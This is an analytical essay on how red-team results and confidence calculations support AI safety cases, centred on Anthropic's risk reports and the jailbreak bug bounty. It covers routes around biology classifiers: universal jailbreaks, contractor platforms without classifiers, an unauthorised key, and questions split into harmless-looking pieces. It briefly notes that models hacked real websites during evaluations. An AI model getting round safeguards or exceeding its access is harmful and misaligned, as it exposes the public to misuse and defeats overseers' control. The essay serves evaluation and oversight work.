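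In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a system has 21 hazards, and there is good evidence that the developer has dealt with all of them. A Dempster–Shafer method scores the support for the claim that the system is safe at 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence for one hazard to point strongly to a problem, the score fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. When they then counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable.

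An AI developer that red-teams its safeguards in 21 dangerous fields could get a similarly misleading result if it found a hole in just one. The sum of doubts would reflect the hole, because 95% doubt about one field limits the bound for the whole case to 5%. But the sum also depends on how the developer counts the fields. Twenty fields with 1% doubt each add 20 points in total. They add only one point if an assessor treats them as a single field with 1% doubt. Assessors therefore have to check that their doubts about individual fields are consistent with their doubt about the whole group.

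Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids these counterexamples. It uses different formulas for different kinds of step, including a weighted average when the subclaims cover separate situations. In their example, three situations carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in their subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average, weighted by risk, is 90.5%.

That average is appropriate if exactly one of the situations will occur, but not for a claim that the safeguards hold in three dangerous fields, because an attacker can choose the weakest. With the same confidence levels, the chance that the safeguards hold in all three is between 65% and 80%. Averaging can also hide a failure, since twenty fields at 80% and one at 5% average 76%. Bloomfield and Rushby require assessors to check that the argument is logically sound before calculating anything, and this check, rather than the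 average, should stop a case with a known hole.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence for the methods they reviewed. Only two had been assessed empirically. One team compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same data to set up and test the method. The other asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen said it would, but they had no data on its accuracy. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should use such methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system until there is better evidence that they work.

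### Finding the weakest part

Numbers can still help people discuss a safety case, because words are easy to misunderstand. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they also mention the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on overly optimistic numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about cold weather.

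In their earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that assessors use the calculation to find the weak parts of an argument and compare ways to improve it, rather than take the total at face value. The ranking of the parts is often much more reliable than the total. If all the doubts in the developer's case were twice as large, the bound would fall from 76% to 52%, and if they were half as large, it would rise to 88%. In both cases, the red-team part would still be the weakest by far. Its doubt is almost 30 times as large as any other, so only a very large error could change that.

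The calculation can also show where work would help most. In Barrett and colleagues' fragment, suppose that resolving a doubt about monitoring would raise confidence in that evidence from 60% to 85%, and resolving a doubt about the shutdown would raise confidence there from 80% to 90%. By the product rule, the first change would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and the second only to 0.20. The sum of doubts would give zero confidence either way, so an assessor using it would have to compare the total doubts, which would fall from 150% to 125% with the first change or to 140% with the second.

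Barrett and colleagues also consider how likely each doubt is to be justified and how much effort it would take to investigate, which makes sense when a safety team has little time. But the estimates have to differ by more than their likely errors to help a team choose which doubts to investigate. The panel's averages for seven of its eight doubts were within 11 points of each other, and each varied by several points between repeats, so they are a poor basis for choosing among those seven.

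A ranking also includes only the parts that someone thought to add. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their fragment covers only financial harm. If a cyberattack could also kill people, for instance by shutting down a hospital, the calculation would leave out any doubt about that risk, and the risk wouldn't appear in the ranking as something to investigate.

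## How published AI risk reports use red-team results

Anthropic has published an argument much like the one in the running example. It concerns people with limited resources who might use Claude to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it relies partly on red teaming to show that safeguards would stop them. Anthropic first set out the argument in May 2025 and rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" in February 2026. In August it raised that rating because of a fault that its red teams could not have found.

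### The argument of May 2025

Anthropic requires stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 and later models of similar ability, and first defended them in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Its policy called for safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse, which Anthropic took to mean finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. The company didn't promise to block every path, and it said confident quantitative statements about the risk weren't yet feasible.

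Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get them, an attacker would probably need a universal jailbreak that keeps the answers detailed and accurate. Such jailbreaks were easy to find online for most models without classifiers, and Anthropic wanted to show through red teaming that they were hard to find for models with classifiers.

Most of the evidence from human testers came from the public challenge of February 2025, described earlier. Anthropic estimates that the four people who answered all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic also compared passing answers with an unguarded model's answers, and the unguarded model's were more detailed on seven of the eight questions. But it acknowledges that much of this gap probably arose because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed. The comparison is therefore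 weak evidence about how good an answer a determined attacker could get.

Anthropic then tried 10,000 automated attacks on the classifiers it planned to release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through. If the attacks were independent, the 95% interval for the share getting through would be roughly 0.2% to 0.4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because Anthropic made all the attacks by applying known jailbreak techniques to the same 25 biology questions. The test also can't show how well the classifiers would block a technique that nobody had thought of yet.

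In another test, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% of attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. Testers had developed those attacks against an early version of the classifiers, so the comparison may overstate the newer ones' advantage.

Anthropic also measured how quickly it could fix a vulnerability. It had a language model write variations on attacks from the first half of a collection of about 16,000 prompts, then trained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could take days.

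Based on this, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10–20% of days, or fewer.

### What the bug bounty supports

The main red-team evidence in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is a permanent bug bounty. Approved testers get special accounts and try to extract answers to eight harmful biology questions, and a program assesses how informative the answers are. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with $26,000 in 2025, and less for jailbreaks that are less general. The bounty has averaged more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025.

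Bounty testers and outside red teams found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. The published text doesn't give the number found. Anthropic uses the bounty to argue that universal jailbreaks are hard to find and that it will usually hear about them in time to respond. A few reported jailbreaks are better evidence for the second claim than none, because a bounty that never paid out might have failed to attract capable testers. Given these jailbreaks, the bounty can't support a claim that none exist, and Anthropic doesn't use it for that.

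In 2025, Anthropic calculated that its top payment was worth $520 an hour to a skilled tester who succeeded after 50 hours. That figure leaves out the time spent by testers who fail. Participants in the public challenge spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 925 for each complete set of answers. At that rate, even the current maximum of $45,000 comes to about $49 an hour. The best testers can expect to succeed more often, and payments for partial success raise the average, but someone with a valuable jailbreak might earn more by selling it. Anthropic looks for black markets for jailbreaks partly to check whether its payments are high enough.

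The eight questions also limit what the bounty can show. Anthropic chose questions that its classifiers block, so testers look for ways around the classifiers rather than for dangerous topics that the classifiers miss. Anthropic checks for missed topics separately, with experts and internal evaluations. In the 2025 tests, the classifiers blocked everything in an internal trial about planning an attack, but only 72.3% and 64.6% of the material in two public test sets. Anthropic hadn't expected to block all of the public material, because those sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions.

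### One day in five to ten

The February report revisits the forecast about public jailbreaks, and much of the biological argument depends on this passage. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. The firms it pays to watch criminal forums hadn't found one in private spaces either, though Anthropic admits they may not have gotten into the right spaces. But the jailbreaks it had learned about privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. It still concluded that highly effective public jailbreaks are rare.

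If public jailbreaks appear independently at a constant rate, and Anthropic would notice each one, then about nine months without any gives an upper limit of about four a year by the 3/*n* rule. Four jailbreaks would be available for a total of 40 days a year (one day in nine) if each took ten days to fix, or 120 days (one day in three) if each took 30. The record therefore supports the original forecast only if a fix takes no more than about 18 days (a fifth of a year divided by four).

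Anthropic doesn't say how long its fixes took. In 2025 it expected simple fixes to take one to ten days and said fundamental vulnerabilities could take weeks or months. The experiment with 16,000 prompts had suggested the technical part of a fix would take only hours, so either the new jailbreaks were harder to fix than the old ones or something else caused the delays.

The forecast also averages over time, so it doesn't show how long a jailbreak stays open, which matters most under Anthropic's own assumptions. Suppose one jailbreak a year becomes public and stays open for 60 days. It would be available on about one day in six, which is within the forecast, but an attacker would have two uninterrupted months of help. The same number of days in scattered short periods would be much less useful to someone who needs guidance throughout a long project. Anthropic would make the claim easier to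 assess by publishing the longest time that any jailbreak stayed open.

### From eight threats to one rating

Public jailbreaks are one of eight ways in which Anthropic thinks an attacker might get persistent help. An attacker might also find a jailbreak alone, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's access, steal the model, obtain a stolen copy, or piece together an answer by asking harmless-looking questions. Anthropic redacted the eighth way. It explains why each of the other seven is unlikely, but gives no individual or total probabilities. Its rating of "very low but not negligible" is a judgement about the whole list.

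Anthropic also uses the red-team results in its argument about attackers who work alone. It argues that extensive testing found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, and that many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the known ones may also block others. That is plausible, but the overlap could equally come from testers searching in similar ways. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to bring in a different kind of attacker and check whether the jailbreaks they find overlap with the known ones.

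Anthropic's claim became more ambitious between the two reports. In 2025 it argued mainly that it had put significant obstacles in an attacker's way. In 2026 it claimed that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk was very low, and that this would hold across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Obstacles alone don't establish that risk is low, because risk also depends on how many people try, how persistent they are and how much harm a success would cause.

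The 2025 plan included offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers search past traffic for jailbreaks. By February 2026, Anthropic had given this less priority because the results weren't actionable enough. Offline monitoring could have revealed an attacker who used a private jailbreak and told nobody, which a bounty or a search of public forums is unlikely to do. So in 2026, not knowing of any such attacker was weaker evidence that none existed than it would have been with the monitoring in place.

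Anthropic lists eight pathways by which it thinks a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that such a list can look complete because each threat on it has an answer. Handling these eight threats is strong evidence that the safeguards would handle others only if the eight resemble a held-out test set, meaning problems that the designers hadn't seen when they built the safeguards. Anthropic had studied all eight in advance. The same objection applies to its list of biological threats, and an example soon emerged.

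### The platforms without classifiers

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, disclosed a way of accessing the models that the February list had left out. Anthropic pays large numbers of people, mostly through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

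The February report had described the trusted users whose access bypassed the classifiers. Apart from users of a product for people with US security clearances, there were up to 10,000 at one life sciences company and a few hundred others. The contractors were a much larger group, and many of their vendors didn't screen them well enough to stop even an attacker with modest resources. Anthropic now thinks someone planning a biological attack could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with a vendor.

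Repeating the red teaming with more testers or higher rewards would not have exposed this, because the bounty testers attacked accounts with working classifiers. Anthropic had a suitable kind of test: it sent identical prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, then checked that all three blocked the same content. But it hadn't thought of the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have shown what was getting through.

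Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors wrote for misuse of the access. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-team transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

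Like a red-team run, the review has an uncertain chance of detecting what it looks for, so its clean result raises the same questions. Staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged. Checking a random sample of the others wouldn't help much, because even if 300 sampled exchanges were all harmless, the upper limit on the harmful share would be 1%, or 1.3 million exchanges. Anthropic could learn more from the red-teaming exercises on the same platforms. If it knows which of those conversations included requests for dangerous biological information, the share of them that Sonnet 5 flagged estimates the model's detection rate.

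The sampling of flagged transcripts also has a weakness. Staff read 30 of the 378 that came from red-team exercises, and an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would have left transcripts among those 378. Even if all 30 were harmless, the 95% upper limit would be about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. Reading the other 348 would have removed this uncertainty with little effort.

It is also only partly reassuring that the conversations were short. On average, each person generated about 2,700 exchanges, far more than the dozens of queries that Anthropic thinks an attacker needs. Someone could have spread those dozens of queries over many short conversations, so it would make sense to review each person's whole history as well as single transcripts.

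After the discovery, Anthropic raised its estimate of the biological risk that its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the gap implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a reasonable response to a missing part in a safety case, because finding one unlisted route shows that the process for listing routes can miss a large one, although it doesn't show how many others exist.

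Earlier checks had missed other faults. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an unauthorised key to its models. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological classifiers. According to thezvi, models also hacked real websites three times during Anthropic evaluations that had unintended internet access, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old runs.

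Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in August as well, again from very low to low, but for a different reason. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it trusted them less, so it chose the higher rating. Conservative Bayesian inference formalises similar caution, but nobody can calculate how much more doubt would raise Anthropic's rating another level.

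### Effort as a measure of safety

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, written partly by AISI researchers, can use red-team results even if the red team gets past the safeguards. The developer measures how much effort the red team needs to get dangerous requests answered, then enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the extra effort would discourage misuse and how much risk would remain. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release so it can respond if a new jailbreak makes misuse easier.

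Measuring how long testers take to find a hole makes better use of noisy results than a simple pass or fail. A hole found after 200 hours is evidence that the safeguards are a serious obstacle, and a tester who gives up after 60 hours shows that finding one would have taken that tester more than 60. An unlucky run changes the estimate of the time needed but doesn't decide the whole case.

Variance still matters, because some attackers may succeed much faster than the average. Suppose half of all attackers would need 10 hours to find a jailbreak, the other half would need 190, and everyone gives up after 80. Half would succeed, even though the average effort needed is 100 hours. The developer therefore needs to know the whole distribution of effort, especially its lower end, which is hard to measure with only a few runs.

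The estimate is even harder to make when some participants stop before succeeding. Participants in the public challenge spent 3,700 hours in total, and four of them answered all eight questions, which is one success per 925 hours. If every hour had the same chance of success, an attacker working full time for two weeks (80 hours) would succeed only about 8% of the time. The four who succeeded took 50 hours on average. Treating that as the typical effort would suggest that the same attacker would usually succeed, because the average leaves out everyone who stopped before finishing.

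With four successes, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from one per 3,400 hours to one per 360, so the chance of success within 80 hours could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The assumption that the chance of success stays constant from hour to hour is also doubtful, since nobody finished in less than 33 hours. Skill, feedback and learning affect how quickly people succeed. A developer could get a better estimate by recording how long every tester worked, including those who gave up, and fitting a survival model, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

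Sharing causes a different problem, because a jailbreak that takes one person hundreds of hours to find may take the next person minutes to copy. How soon the developer notices and fixes it then matters more than how long it took to find. This is why continued monitoring is essential to the example case, and why the slow fixes in Anthropic's February report matter so much to its risk estimate.

If the red team uses automated attackers, the developer also has to convert their time into novice hours. This conversion has no fixed rate, since an AI model may try thousands of variations in an hour and still miss something a person would think of immediately. To estimate a rate, the developer would have to test human and automated attackers on systems with known vulnerabilities and compare how long each takes. Without that comparison, the uplift model could produce a risk estimate that looks precise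 but depends on an arbitrary conversion rate.

### METR's review

Some other evidence in these reports is, like red-team results, weaker than the conclusion it supports. Anthropic concluded in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

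METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the argument itself, which addressed full automation but left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

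The missing answer is the least important of these problems. If the respondents were a random sample and none said "yes", the 95% upper limit on the share who would say "yes" would be 17% with 16 people and 18% with 15. A larger sample would narrow the range but wouldn't correct a misjudgement that most employees share, just as more red-team runs don't correct an attacker's blind spot.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. But it accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. METR also relied on the absence of public reports of such automation. That absence is reasonable support if the automation would be hard to hide, but a company that had automated its research might have reasons to keep it secret.

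The same distinction applies to red teaming. Five clean runs are poor evidence that a system is safe, even if it is. A reviewer who believes the system is safe for other reasons should still judge the runs insufficient. Otherwise the developer may rely on the same weak method for its next model, when those other reasons no longer hold.

METR could make these criticisms partly because Anthropic gave it material that the public didn't see, including details of the survey questions and an internal review. METR examined only the section on automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't done so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

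### What the documents disclose

How far outsiders can check a result depends on the details that the developer publishes. Anthropic's disclosures vary a good deal between tests.

| Evidence | Amount of testing | Result | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge (2025) | 339 testers past the first question | Four answered all eight | Minimum and average effort of those four |
| Automated attacks (2025) | 10,000 attacks based on 25 questions | 99.7% blocked | None |
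| Bug bounty (from May 2025) | More than 100 active testers a month | Some jailbreaks, number not given | None |
| Trial of help with weapon planning, Claude Opus 4 | Two days to draft a plan | 63% score, against 25% without the model | ±13 points |

The bug bounty is the most recent red-team evidence in the table and the hardest to assess. Readers don't know how many hours the testers worked or how many jailbreaks they found, so they can't estimate a rate or tell whether jailbreaks are becoming rarer. Anthropic redacted some of this material for public safety. Details of a jailbreak could help attackers, but it is harder to see how the total hours or number of findings would.

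In the weapon-planning trial, which measured Claude Opus 4's ability rather than its safeguards, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But their score was uncertain by 13 points, and a score 13 points higher would have put the ratio at about 3.0, even with the other group's score fixed at 25%. The trial therefore couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic gave it the stronger protections as a precaution.

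It was also cautious in reporting some laboratory-planning tests as the best of five attempts, since this makes a model look more capable. Claude Haiku 4.5, which has only the weaker protections, scored 0.76 on one of these tests, against a threshold of 0.8. That margin is small, and the best of five can change when someone repeats the test, so a reader would want to see all five scores or a second set of five.

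Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave attack success rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts, so readers could see how much persistence helps an attacker. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic says it holds its judgement about biological risk with "some uncertainty" and keeps the safeguards it used for Fable 5. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the uncertainty comes from a few noisy tests or from something that every test might have missed.

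The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, sets a more general standard. Its safety and security chapter calls for evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result should be accurate for the test itself, the test should represent real use well, and others should be able to get the same result. The Code also calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking.

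For a red-team exercise, reproducibility would mean repeating the whole search and publishing how much the results varied. Internal validity would require checks on the judge. External validity would require evidence that the attacker resembles real ones and that the safeguards run everywhere people can access the model. The Code sets no minimum number of runs and no maximum width for uncertainty intervals, so developers and regulators still have to decide how much results can vary before they no longer support a safety claim.
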